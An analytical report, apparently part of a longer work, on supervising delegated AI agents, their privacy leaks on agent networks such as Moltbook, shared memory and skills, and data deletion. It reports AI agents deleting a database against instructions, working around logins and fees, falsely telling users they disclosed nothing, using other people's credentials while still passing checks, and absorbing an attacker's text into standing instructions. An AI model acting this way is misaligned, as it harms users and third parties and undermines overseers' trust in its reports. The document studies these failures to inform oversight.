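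Some agents stop when they should. One research model in these cases first thought it was in a simulation, then recognised the name of a real company and treated that company as out of bounds. Another model stopped only after researchers told it clearly that it had no authorisation. This supports giving explicit instructions, although here they came after the agent had started. Claude Code, as described earlier, often stops on its own to offer its user a choice.

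Users would apparently tolerate more questions from agents, though perhaps not forty an hour. In the Reddit posts, complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that asked needlessly. Mittal and colleagues' participants also rated needless questions among the least serious failures.

### Which tasks can go unwatched

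Searching, comparing and drafting need the least supervision, because the principal sees the result before anyone acts on it. If the agent misreads her request, she loses some time but can correct it with another sentence. She still has to check important facts herself, since an agent that misreports its work may also misreport what it read.

For work that the principal can test and undo, such as code on a separate copy of a project, instructions and later inspection can replace most watching. She has to inspect the work itself, such as the changed files or the replies waiting in the outbox. The agent's summary is a poor substitute when it mentions only one action in eleven. Testing can also miss faults, as it did for the programmers who missed most of the hidden defects, so this approach works best where a missed fault would be easy to repair later.

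When an agent makes many small decisions about other people, such as the secretary agent's refusals, instructing it and later inspecting its decisions may work better than watching it. Any mistakes it makes before the first inspection affect the people who write in during that time, which is a reason to inspect after two days rather than a month.

Instructions and inspection are not enough for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a manuscript, filing a form with the police or deleting a database. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database against its instructions. Holding such actions until a person approves them, or denying the agent permission to take them, is safer. A hold also gives the principal the last look that the students wanted, so it is worth having for some messages even if the agent never makes a mistake.

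Tasks on other people's websites also need firm limits, because the agent will run into fees, logins and forms, the obstacles that Claude worked around. The owners of those sites never agreed to the delegation and cannot read the agent's log. A principal who sends an agent to collect data can withhold payment details, stored passwords and any means of submitting forms, and accept that the agent will sometimes collect less than she asked for.

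A single job often contains several of these types. When the group leader has her agent organise the workshop, it can compare hotels without review. It can also reserve rooms with free cancellation, as long as she checks the reservations before the cancellation deadline. The agent should not commit to the contract with the hotel until she has reviewed it.

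## What agents on shared networks reveal about people

The group leader can easily see that a hotel contract needs her review. A sentence that reveals private information is harder to spot because it can be harmless in one message and damaging in another. Suppose she tells her agent about a diagnosis so it can arrange her hospital appointments. The agent has to tell the clinic, but it should not mention the diagnosis on a public forum, even in a friendly post about her busy week.

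### One diagnosis in two settings

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the best-known account of this difference in a 2004 law review article. According to her theory, contextual integrity, privacy means that information moves only as the norms of its original setting allow. Those norms cover the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. When a patient tells her new doctor about an old diagnosis in confidence, for use in her treatment, the doctor may tell a specialist on the same terms. If the patient's agent posts the diagnosis on a forum, it breaks the norm because the recipients and the terms have changed.

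An agent can reveal private information without any intruder being involved. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) describes an OpenAI demonstration from December 2024 in which ChatGPT wrote the email for an office gift exchange. The email told everyone who was giving what to whom, and asked them to keep it a surprise. ChatGPT needed the full list to write the email, but it sent that list to people who should each have seen only their own assignment.

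A human secretary who handles both medical letters and press enquiries keeps them apart without being told to. An agent often has a single memory for mail, health and work, and uses whatever seems relevant to the task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make this worse. Such a model may, for example, mention a family inheritance dispute in a visa application.

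In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between privacy and helpfulness. An agent without memory disclosed something inappropriate in 3% of their test scenarios but was helpful in only 34%. Agents with memory disclosed something inappropriate in 58% to 72%. The risk also grows with use. In tests Mireshghallah reports, leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 requests to the same model.

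### How agents post on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that looks much like Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Meta agreed to buy it on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Its agents run on OpenClaw, which the students in the email study also used.

To join, an owner links a Twitter account and names the agent. OpenClaw then wakes the agent at set intervals and gives it a checklist. The agent reads the feed, votes, comments and writes at most one post every half hour. Under the platform's rules, owners can watch and can change their agents' settings, but cannot post themselves. No person has to approve a post before it appears.

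The same agent can sort someone's mail and chat on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and another file that serves as its memory. On the platform, the agent may also have weeks of conversation with its owner to draw on, and access to documents on the owner's computer.

Moltbook showed about 1.6 million registered agents on 2 February, but only 20,894 had posted. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia later counted about 185,000 active agents and over 4 million posts in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people used an unsecured database to pose as agents and staged some of the site's most famous posts.

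### What 10,659 agents posted about their owners

Each agent's page names its owner's Twitter account, so researchers can compare what the agent and its owner write. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents to their owners and compared 44,588 Moltbook posts with 69,559 tweets on 43 features, covering topics, moral and political values, emotional tone, and style.

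Agents resembled their own owners on 37 of the 43 features. For instance, if an owner wrote about cryptocurrency more than other owners did, the agent tended to write about it more than other agents did. The resemblance was weak, though. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that agents and owners rank in exactly the same order, the median feature scored 0.067 and the highest, the use of capital letters, scored 0.174. For comparison, Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the consistency of one person's style across two platforms at about 0.10 to 0.15. The matches disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the pairs of agents and owners, so a shared interest in AI and cryptocurrency across the whole site does not explain them.

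Luo and colleagues tested whether owners had simply told their agents what to be like by looking at the half of the agents that had no public profile text, and 33 of the 37 features still matched. This doesn't rule out instructions, because an agent with an empty profile can still have long private configuration files. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to resemble them in others, which Luo and colleagues think fits everyday use better than deliberate setup. They say the evidence is consistent with everyday use as the explanation, but don't claim to have proved it. They also argue that owners must have influenced agents rather than the reverse, because the owners' tweets came first. But they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, so some may date from after the agent started posting.

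Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then checked every post for personal information about the owner. Luo and colleagues kept only the findings the model marked as high-confidence and removed any kind of information that already appeared in the agent's public profile. That left 6,220 posts (14.0%), from 34.6% of the agents.

| Kind of information | Share of agents that disclosed it | Example |
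|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 27.3% | The owner develops Android apps |
| Location | 12.1% | The owner lives in Toronto |
| Relationships | 6.1% | The owner complains about a partner's loud breathing |
| Routines | 4.6% | The owner gets a briefing at 06:25 every morning |
| Finances | 4.0% | Courts have seized the owner's bank accounts |
| Health | 1.0% | The owner has a severe chronic illness |

Most of the 34.6% therefore concerns jobs and places, which many owners would happily tell a stranger. Between 4% and 5% of agents disclosed something about health or money. That share is much smaller, but it covers only one week, during which half the agents posted no more than twice. Among agents with at least five posts, 47.9% had made any kind of disclosure.

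Each standard deviation of closer resemblance between an agent and its owner went with a 1.32 percentage point higher chance of disclosure. If an average agent has a 34.6% chance, one that is a standard deviation more like its owner has about 35.9%. One that is a standard deviation less like its owner still has about 33.3%, so low resemblance gives the owner little protection. The difference rose to 3.4 points among owners with ten tweets to compare, perhaps because more tweets give a better measurement. Luo and colleagues write that agents which mirror their owners are "fundamentally more likely" to expose them, which is too strong for a gap of this size.

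### How far to trust the Moltbook figures

When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, they disagreed with 12% of the model's high-confidence findings and found that it had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it had cleared. They had also set aside the medium-confidence findings, more than half of which were correct. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives about 8,000 posts with disclosures, so 6,220 is probably an undercount.

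A more serious problem is that nobody asked the owners whether the disclosures were true or wanted. An agent can invent a bankruptcy for its "human" because it makes a better story, and neither the model nor the researchers could detect this. Some owners may also have wanted their agents to talk about them. Luo and colleagues point out that 47% of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking, which few owners would have requested, and that three agents revealed things that did not appear in their owners' tweets. These findings make it likely that many disclosures were unwanted, but don't show how many.

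If people wrote some of the posts while pretending to be agents, those posts would naturally resemble them. The posts were spread fairly evenly over the day and night, which suggests that machines wrote them, although owners in many time zones could produce the same pattern. Luo and colleagues also removed the 2,142 agents with the most irregular gaps between posts, and the link between resemblance and disclosure hardly changed. Neither check would detect an owner who tells her agent what to write.

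The data covers Moltbook's first week and its early users, many of them in software or cryptocurrency. They may have been more careless than later users, or more skilled at setting up an agent. The study is good evidence that agents in ordinary use publicly reveal things about their owners even when no one attacks them, but its percentages may not hold for a professor's email agent.

### A network where every secret was known

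In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) avoided the problem of unknown owners by building a simulated Moltbook with 2,533 agents and inventing an owner for each. They described each owner in about 97 entries covering identity, finance, health, mental health, legal matters, relationships, housing, employment, education and schedules.

The agents, which ran on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, wrote 111,209 posts and replies over 25 simulated days. About 1.8% revealed something from the owner's profile. The rate was under 2% in some technical communities and over 16% in the introductions community. A reply was eight times as likely to reveal something if the previous reply had (12.8% against 1.6%). Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this as peer pressure, but part of the gap may be because some threads invite agents to talk about their owners.

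The researchers then placed single agents, running on seven models from OpenAI and Google, in a frozen copy of the network. In four of the copy's five versions, they had planted popular posts in which other agents chatted about their owners' private lives. OpenAI's models leaked private information at a rate of 45.3%, compared with 19.95% on an existing test that uses single requests. In half the runs, the researchers explicitly told the agent not to disclose private information, but leakage stayed above 37.8%.

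The 37.8% figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Most of the test environments were built to encourage disclosure, and each agent could see its owner's entire profile, whether or not it needed any of it. Priyanshu and colleagues call their counts an upper bound, because the model that judged the posts only approximates what the norms would allow. They also report average rates of 27.8% to 36.4% for the ten profiles in this test, so the 37.8% presumably leaves out some of the models.

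The differences between models are more useful to someone choosing an agent. Instructions cut leaking messages by 79% for GPT-5 (from 2,296 to 482), but by only 20% for the older GPT-4o. A principal who writes "never discuss my health" in her agenda may get a lot of protection or very little, depending on the model, and she can't tell which from the wording.

### People who never delegated anything

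Moltbook owners choose to connect their agents, but the agents can also reveal private information about people who made no such choice. In one case that Luo and colleagues examined, an agent posted about the medical condition of its owner's child. *Agents of Chaos* describes a deliberate test with a similar result. The researchers put sensitive details in ordinary emails without marking them as secret, and someone other than the owner then asked the agent what the emails contained. The agent handed over the text, which included a secret about the owner and another about a woman named Natalie.

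Personal assistants collect such information even when they never post anything. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026, and EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* notes that its suggested uses include answering email. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which is based on Muse's internal instructions, reports that every hour Muse updates pages about its user and the people in the user's chats, messages and emails, including people who don't use Muse. The pages record how these people met, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" among them. Krištopaitytė's *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (2026) reports that there is no way to opt out.

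Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It replied that Muse remembers what its users choose to share about other people so that it can be helpful, and that no other user's agent can access that information. This reply has some merit, because the secretary agent can't answer a student without remembering who she is and when her thesis is due, and a human secretary would remember too.

But an agent can move information improperly even when its user chose to share it. A student who tells her group leader that she is ill and needs an extension expects the leader to use this to move a deadline. If an agent records the illness on a page about her, beside a quarrel she had with a colleague, it has moved the information into a new setting, even if no outsider reads the page. The student didn't agree to this and probably doesn't know about it. Patients could face the same problem. *Emerging Risks of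 AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) warns that hospital agents that exchange information might share patients' records unintentionally, though this is a prediction, not a report of cases.

### What the safeguards cost

Some people already manually separate what AI assistants remember about them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with disabled people who wanted an AI assistant to know about their disability in some conversations but not others, and who kept these contexts apart themselves. One participant regularly asked each assistant what it knew about them, found the answers "90% right", and corrected the rest. This worked, but it took a lot of effort, and mainly the people with the most technical skill could do it. One participant complained that the memory settings were "quite buried".

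Software can limit what information an agent carries from one setting to another. Goel and colleagues tested a recall policy, a rule for what an agent may retrieve from memory in each setting. Inappropriate disclosures occurred in 32% of scenarios with the policy, compared with 58% to 72% without it, but agents were somewhat less helpful. They argue that the memory system should apply such rules itself, because an agent working on a task will use any information that helps.

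Separate memories matter even more when several people's agents work together. In tests in *PiSAs* (2026), adding a shared memory raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong users from 11.0% to 36.5%. It also halved the number of messages the agents exchanged and made their work more complete, so people will want one. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that splitting a memory also causes a problem, because one entry may make no sense without another. If the agent files "don't tell him yet" under work and his name under family, it can no longer identify the person it should keep the information from.

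Limiting an agent's information works best when the agent doesn't need the missing information for its tasks. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 287 invented cases in which masking the private details in an agent's memory cut disclosure from 13.9% to zero, but also cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. A milder method, which removed only the cues that memory entries had in common, reduced disclosure to 5.6% and left completion almost unchanged at 19.2%.

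A check before posting could catch much of what remains. The group leader could not read up to 48 posts a day herself, but a model could. As a rough estimate from the Moltbook study's error rates, holding back every post that Claude Haiku flagged with high or medium confidence would have stopped about 93% of the disclosing posts, along with roughly 2,100 harmless ones. The 93% is uncertain because it depends on six missed disclosures in a sample of 361 posts.

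Such a check looks for private information in the text, so it can miss disclosures that the text never states. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an observer can sometimes infer that an agent has a particular fact in its memory, such as a pregnancy, from writing that never mentions it. An agent's actions can also reveal facts. In *AgentTell* (2026), which tested agents that use a web browser, an agent revealed its user's religion by registering through a particular congregation's page. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions where something leaked, the agent wrongly told its user that it had disclosed no personal details.

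For a public forum, the simplest and probably best safeguard is a second agent that has never had access to the owner's mail, files or conversations. Its posts will be less personal, but forum posts rarely need details such as the owner's medical history. A second agent doesn't help with correspondence, where the agent has to know private things to be useful. A recall policy and a check on outgoing messages are worth the trouble there, though neither gives complete protection. The student whose illness is mentioned in the owner's mail controls none of these safeguards.

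### Control over what she cannot foresee

A principal can be in control without predicting each disclosure. The group leader couldn't predict everything a human secretary would say on the phone either. She would rely on the secretary to know which matters are confidential, and to keep another matter private if she asked. This is the tracking condition applied to disclosure. The agent withholds a fact because a norm protects it, and would share it otherwise.

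She can test for this by running the agent twice, as with the refusals to students. She might put an invented fact in its memory, such as an operation in May, and let it write on a test forum for one week with the fact marked as private and another week with it unmarked. If the agent mentions the operation about as often both times, her wishes about privacy make no difference to what it reveals. GPT-5 would probably have done fairly well on this test and GPT-4o badly.

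If the agent fails, she can still keep the fact of her operation out of its reach. This control is cruder, since the agent also can't mention the operation to her doctor. But it lets her predict what matters most, because the agent can't reveal information it never had.

Someone who freely chose to connect a mail-reading agent to Moltbook, with no limits and no such test, still had neither kind of control over what it revealed. Under strict answerability, she owes an explanation to anyone whose information it exposed.

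Better control over the agent would not protect everyone whose information is in the group leader's mailbox. Suppose she tells her agent that it may mention the student's illness to colleagues, and it does. She is fully in control, but the agent has broken the terms on which the student told her. Goel and colleagues hold that a user's own policy should take precedence over the ordinary norms of a setting. That is reasonable for facts about the user herself, but much harder to defend for the student's illness, because the group leader's permission cannot change the terms the student set.

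## What agents learn from shared networks, and whether people can refuse or undo it

Agents on a shared network also learn from each other. The group leader's agent can pick up another group's way of working, and what she tells her agent can affect how strangers' agents behave. How much of this she can refuse or undo depends mainly on where the learned information is stored.

### Three routes

An agent can learn from other people's agents by reading what they post, by drawing on a shared store of memories and skills, or by running on a model that its provider trained on many users' sessions. Skills are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them for a task.

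| Route | What is kept, and where | Who can see it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading posts | The post, on the platform, and perhaps a note in the reading agent's memory | Anyone on the platform can see the post, but usually only the agent's owner can see the note | The poster or the platform can delete the post, but each owner must delete her own agent's note |
| Common store | Facts, procedures and sometimes preferences, on the operator's server | Everyone with access to the store | Usually an administrator |
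| Trained model | Session records, at the provider, and their effect on the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Some of the provider's staff can see the records, but nobody can simply read a lesson in the weights | The user can delete the record, but removing its effect generally means retraining |

Programmers already use Copilot Memory, a shared store for GitHub's coding agents. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of an agent that notices that three files must always show the same version number. The agent saves this fact with references to the three places in the code, and other agents check those references before relying on the fact.

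According to GitHub's documentation, everyone who uses the feature on a project can draw on such facts. Only people who can edit the project can cause an agent to add one, and the project's owners can delete them. A user's personal preferences apply only to that user's sessions, though on company plans an administrator can also view and delete them. Any entry unused for 28 days disappears.

### What pooling gains

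When agents share a memory store, they can avoid mistakes that one of them has already made. In GitHub's trials with real developers, 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes were merged into the project when it had memory, compared with 83% when it did not. GitHub was testing its own product, and some of the gain may come from an agent remembering its own earlier work on the project rather than from anything it learned from other people.

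In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents for 20 simulated users either their own user's past experience or that experience plus a shared pool. On web-browsing tasks, the pool raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. For one of these models, they also varied how often the user's own history covered the website in question, and found that the pool mostly helped users who were new to the site. The gain was 4.1 points when the history never covered the site, 1.3 points when it did about half the time, and zero when it nearly always did.

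The benefit of pooling experience also depends on good sources. Hu and colleagues found that the advantage of pooling fell from 4.7 points to 0.3 when the experience came from agents' own runs, including their mistakes, instead of human demonstrations. *CoMem* (2026) found that several ordinary designs for shared memory did worse than no memory at all. In one comparison, success on planning tasks fell from 68% to 60%. A pool that admitted only tested lessons did better than no memory.

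*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. Eight simulated users worked with agents during the day. At night, another agent read all their sessions, rewrote the shared skills and tested the new versions. Everyone received the versions that did better the next morning. Over six days, scores rose from 23% to 35% on search tasks and from 24% to 32% on safety tasks. The trial was small, and most of the improvements were mundane, such as checking that a file exists before opening it.

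Pooling can also save time. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their experience reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500. The total was the same, so pooling divided the work among the agents but didn't help them learn more from each question.

### A habit from another group

Suppose the group leader's department gives its secretary agents a common store of skills. A neighbouring group likes to circulate its work early, and its agent has learned to attach the latest draft whenever a collaborator asks how a project is going. This works well, so the procedure goes into the store. The next week, a collaborator asks the group leader's agent about a grant application, and the agent sends him her half-finished draft. Her agenda has a rule against sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group, but none about grant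 drafts, because her agent had never sent one.

Her agent's behaviour changed although she had changed nothing. The agent is following a human reason, but that reason is the neighbouring group's, not hers, so the agent fails the tracking condition. She may find the draft when she checks the week's mail, but she will probably look for the cause in her own instructions.

Testing a skill before sharing it might not prevent this. The nightly test in *SkillClaw* compares how well and how reliably the old and new versions complete tasks, and a skill that gives collaborators the drafts they want would do well by those measures. Ma and colleagues also note that users see none of this process. They intend this as a convenience, but it gives a principal no opportunity to object.

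*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. In one example, a user of a hospital database tells an agent that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent saves this, and when a colleague later asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, it answers two instead of zero. Across three datasets, harmless conventions like this one changed the results of 57% to 71% of later users' runs. When the convention was a way of working, such as forwarding drafts, the figure was 44% to 67%.

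These rates are probably much higher than an office would see, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors for other users, paired them with related tasks, and used GPT-4o, an older model. But the agent had completed all of these tasks correctly without the shared memory, so sharing caused the errors.

Yang and colleagues then had a model remove personal conventions from each record before saving it. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% where the store held conversations, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets, where the store also held program code. Conventions are harder to remove from a working procedure than from a sentence, so this method may work less well on shared skills.

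Labelling each entry with its owner helps but doesn't fully stop agents from mixing users up. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their system that showed agents other users' preferences, marked them as someone else's, and told the agents not to follow them. One agent still ordered a hot drink for a user who wanted extra ice, because another user had ordered it hot. Another booked a business-class flight for a user who should have flown economy. An automated audit confirmed this kind of mix-up in about 3.5% of the failed tasks where the agent had seen other users' preferences. The rate is low, but the same mistake does more damage when it involves a password. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that agents sometimes used another person's login details from a shared memory, mainly when the current user had none stored for that service and the entry read as if it were hers. In 29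 runs, the agent used someone else's access token and still passed the official test of whether it had done the task.

The evidence is more mixed for agents that only read each other's posts. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and found that they adopted the norms of the communities where they posted and drifted further from their declared personas after popular posts. But *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research in which an agent's behaviour depended mainly on its configuration file and very little on social feedback. This is reassuring only if the owner alone can edit that file. When Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* tested attacks on an internal platform, one agent added an attacker's text to its standing instructions without its principal's knowledge.

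*Always-On Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes that saving an entry in a shared store must never silently widen the group of people it applies to. The neighbouring group's habit was fine until the store applied it to the whole department. The main design that Hu and colleagues tested goes further. It shares procedures, including reminders of which preferences to look up, but takes the preferences themselves only from the current user. On average, agents with this design completed more tasks than agents that could also see other people's preferences. A principal can therefore get most of the benefit of pooling without adopting other people's preferences.

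The two-run test described earlier also works here, with the store connected for one run and disconnected for the other. If the agent forwards drafts only when the store is connected, the group leader knows the habit came from the store. Switching to another model may not remove the habit, because *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that stored lessons remained useful when a different model used them.

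### Training on harmless data

When a provider trains a model on users' sessions, the loss of discretion that *Privacy Collapse* warns about can occur even if the training data contains no secrets and no improper disclosures. This is separate from the more obvious risk that the model will memorise and repeat somebody's secret.

The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asked before looking through the user's emails and files. In the other, it used whatever it judged relevant without asking, which was appropriate in that role. The researchers trained copies of the same models on each set of answers, then tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios in which an agent had to decide whether to reveal something personal. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy. Models trained not to ask lost 70%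 on average, and the worst fell from about 90% correct to under 12%.

Ordinary data had a smaller effect. After training on real customer-support conversations or on emotionally supportive dialogues, two models lost between 17% and 24% of their accuracy on the privacy test. Training on school mathematics problems made almost no difference. The models trained on conversations changed by at most 2% on a standard test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks, and their general knowledge held steady or improved. A developer who ran only those tests would have released the models without noticing the drop in privacy accuracy.

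Showing a model up to 256 examples of the same eager behaviour in its prompt, without training it on them, had no measurable effect on privacy. The damage therefore seems to come from changing the weights during training, which users can't undo the way they can clear a prompt.

The result may not carry over fully to commercial training. The models were older, and each was trained briefly on a single kind of data, whereas a provider mixes many kinds and can add examples of discretion. Replacing half the eager examples with cautious ones reduced the worst model's loss from 98% to 65%, and removing the most harmful tenth of the supportive dialogues reduced the loss for the model trained on them from 24% to 15%. Still, assistants in agent sessions often rightly use private information to get a job done, so a provider that trains on these sessions should test for this effect specifically.

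### What survives deletion

Suppose the group leader regrets telling her agent about a student's illness and asks it to forget. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, listed at the machine learning conference ICML) tested what such a request achieves when the agent keeps summaries as well as the original conversations.

Researchers planted invented codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in old chats, let the system build its memory, deleted the codes in various ways and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. When they deleted only the original conversation, the code could still be recovered from a summary in about 20% of cases. For the summaries, this was no better than deleting nothing, because the deletion didn't change them. The rate was this low only because most summaries had never included the code.

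Any one of three fixes reduced recovery to zero: writing the summaries again from the cleaned conversation, deleting the code from every copy, or replacing it everywhere with "[REDACTED]".

The deletion test used only 50 chat histories. Chen and colleagues also point out that the test looked for exact codes, while real secrets can survive in paraphrase. For example, a search for "chronic illness" will miss "needs flexible deadlines for medical reasons" in a summary about the student. Zero recovery in this test is therefore a minimum standard for a memory system and doesn't guarantee that the system has forgotten a fact.

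Summarising conversations makes information harder to delete, but it also makes it harder to extract. Before any deletion, storing only key facts instead of full conversations cut successful extraction of the codes by about 60%, and the agents remembered nearly as much that was useful to the user.

In real products, too, asking an agent to forget something may not delete it. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking an agent to forget an entry in Copilot Memory only lowers the entry's rating. To delete it permanently, a user has to go to GitHub's settings. Deleting a fact about a project removes it for everyone who uses memory in that project.

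A lesson that many sessions produced together is much harder to remove. If the department's store built its forwarding skill from a dozen sessions, deleting one of them leaves the skill unchanged. Someone has to record which sessions each skill came from and rebuild it without the deleted ones. A trained model has the same problem, and rebuilding it can cost millions. Researchers on "machine unlearning" look for cheaper methods, such as training separate parts of a model on separate portions of the data so that only one part needs retraining. Adjusting a finished model is cheaper still, but it is hard to prove that this removes everything the model learned from the deleted data.

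### Learning without collecting or exposing the data

Since deletion is so difficult, it may be better to limit what the provider collects and what the model can absorb. Federated learning does the first. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016, and it works in rounds:

1. The provider sends the current model to many users' devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on the data it holds.
3. Each device sends back only the changes to the model's weights.
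4. The provider averages the changes, giving more weight to devices with more data, and starts again.

With federated learning, the group leader's mail would never leave her computer, which would send the provider only changes to the model. *FederatedSkill* (2026) applies this approach to agents' skills. But the changes can reveal the data used to make them, and researchers have reconstructed images and text this way. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the provider see only the combined changes from many devices. The finished model can still memorise something from the group leader's mail, because it is still trained on that mail.

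Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal about any single record. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

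Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the record would make no difference. Developers cap how much each record can change the model during training and then add random noise. Most also accept a very small probability that the e^ε limit fails.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular session was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes's rule, an observer who studies the model should multiply those odds by how many times more likely training was to produce that model with the session than without it. With ε = 1, that factor is at most e, or about 2.72. The odds can therefore rise to at most 2.72 to 9, which is a probability of 2.72/11.72, or about 23%, so the observer still can't be confident that the session was included.

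The guarantee covers only one record. If the student's illness comes up in five sessions, removing all five can change the likelihood of a result by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the same 10% suspicion could then rise to 94%. Developers can treat everything from one user as a single record, which protects the group leader however often she mentions something. The student doesn't get the same protection, because her illness may also appear in sessions belonging to her colleagues and the administrative staff, and each of those users counts as a separate record.

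Differential privacy also allows a model to learn general patterns, including ones that make it possible to guess well about someone whose data was not in the training set. It applies only to training, so it does not stop an agent from disclosing what it reads in its principal's mailbox.

The noise also makes models less capable. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from the start with differential privacy, and said it was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google trained it at ε = 2 for each passage of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At that level, a 10% suspicion that a passage was in the training data could rise to about 45%.

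### Consent and the right to erasure

Refusing to contribute data is easier than undoing a contribution, but users usually have to opt out themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting already on. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and normally 30 days if they don't. OpenAI also trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts that year unless the user turned this off. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. A professor may therefore have to opt out if she uses her own account but not if she uses her university's.

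Memory has separate settings, and turning it off doesn't by itself determine whether a provider may train on the same sessions. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that individual subscribers would have the shared memory unless they opted out. On company plans, an administrator has to allow it first. In May, GitHub improved the prompt that asks permission to save a memory, so that it now shows whether only the user or everyone working on the project will see the memory. This prompt is a better basis for consent than a general setting because the user can see what she is sharing and with whom, but people often approve prompts without reading them.

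Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A provider that relies on an opt-out therefore needs another legal basis, usually its "legitimate interests". In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can in principle cover training an AI model. The provider must show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interests. People can object to this use of their data, and health information has stricter protection.

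The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure. They can have their personal data deleted if, for example, the provider no longer needs it, they withdraw the consent the provider relied on, or they object and the provider has no overriding reason to keep processing it. The provider normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, but it can cover a stored conversation or a summary that still identifies the person.

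Whether it reaches a trained model is less certain. The Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it is insignificant, and that regulators must decide this case by case. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order a provider to delete the dataset or even the model, though few individual requests are likely to lead to that. Under Anthropic's policy, deleting a chat or opting out kept the data out of future training but did not remove it from models already trained.

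The student has these rights too, even though she never used the agent. But to exercise them, she has to know that the group leader's agent processed her message and which company received it. The group leader can best protect her by turning off training before connecting the mailbox, because opting out later will not change a model already trained on its messages.
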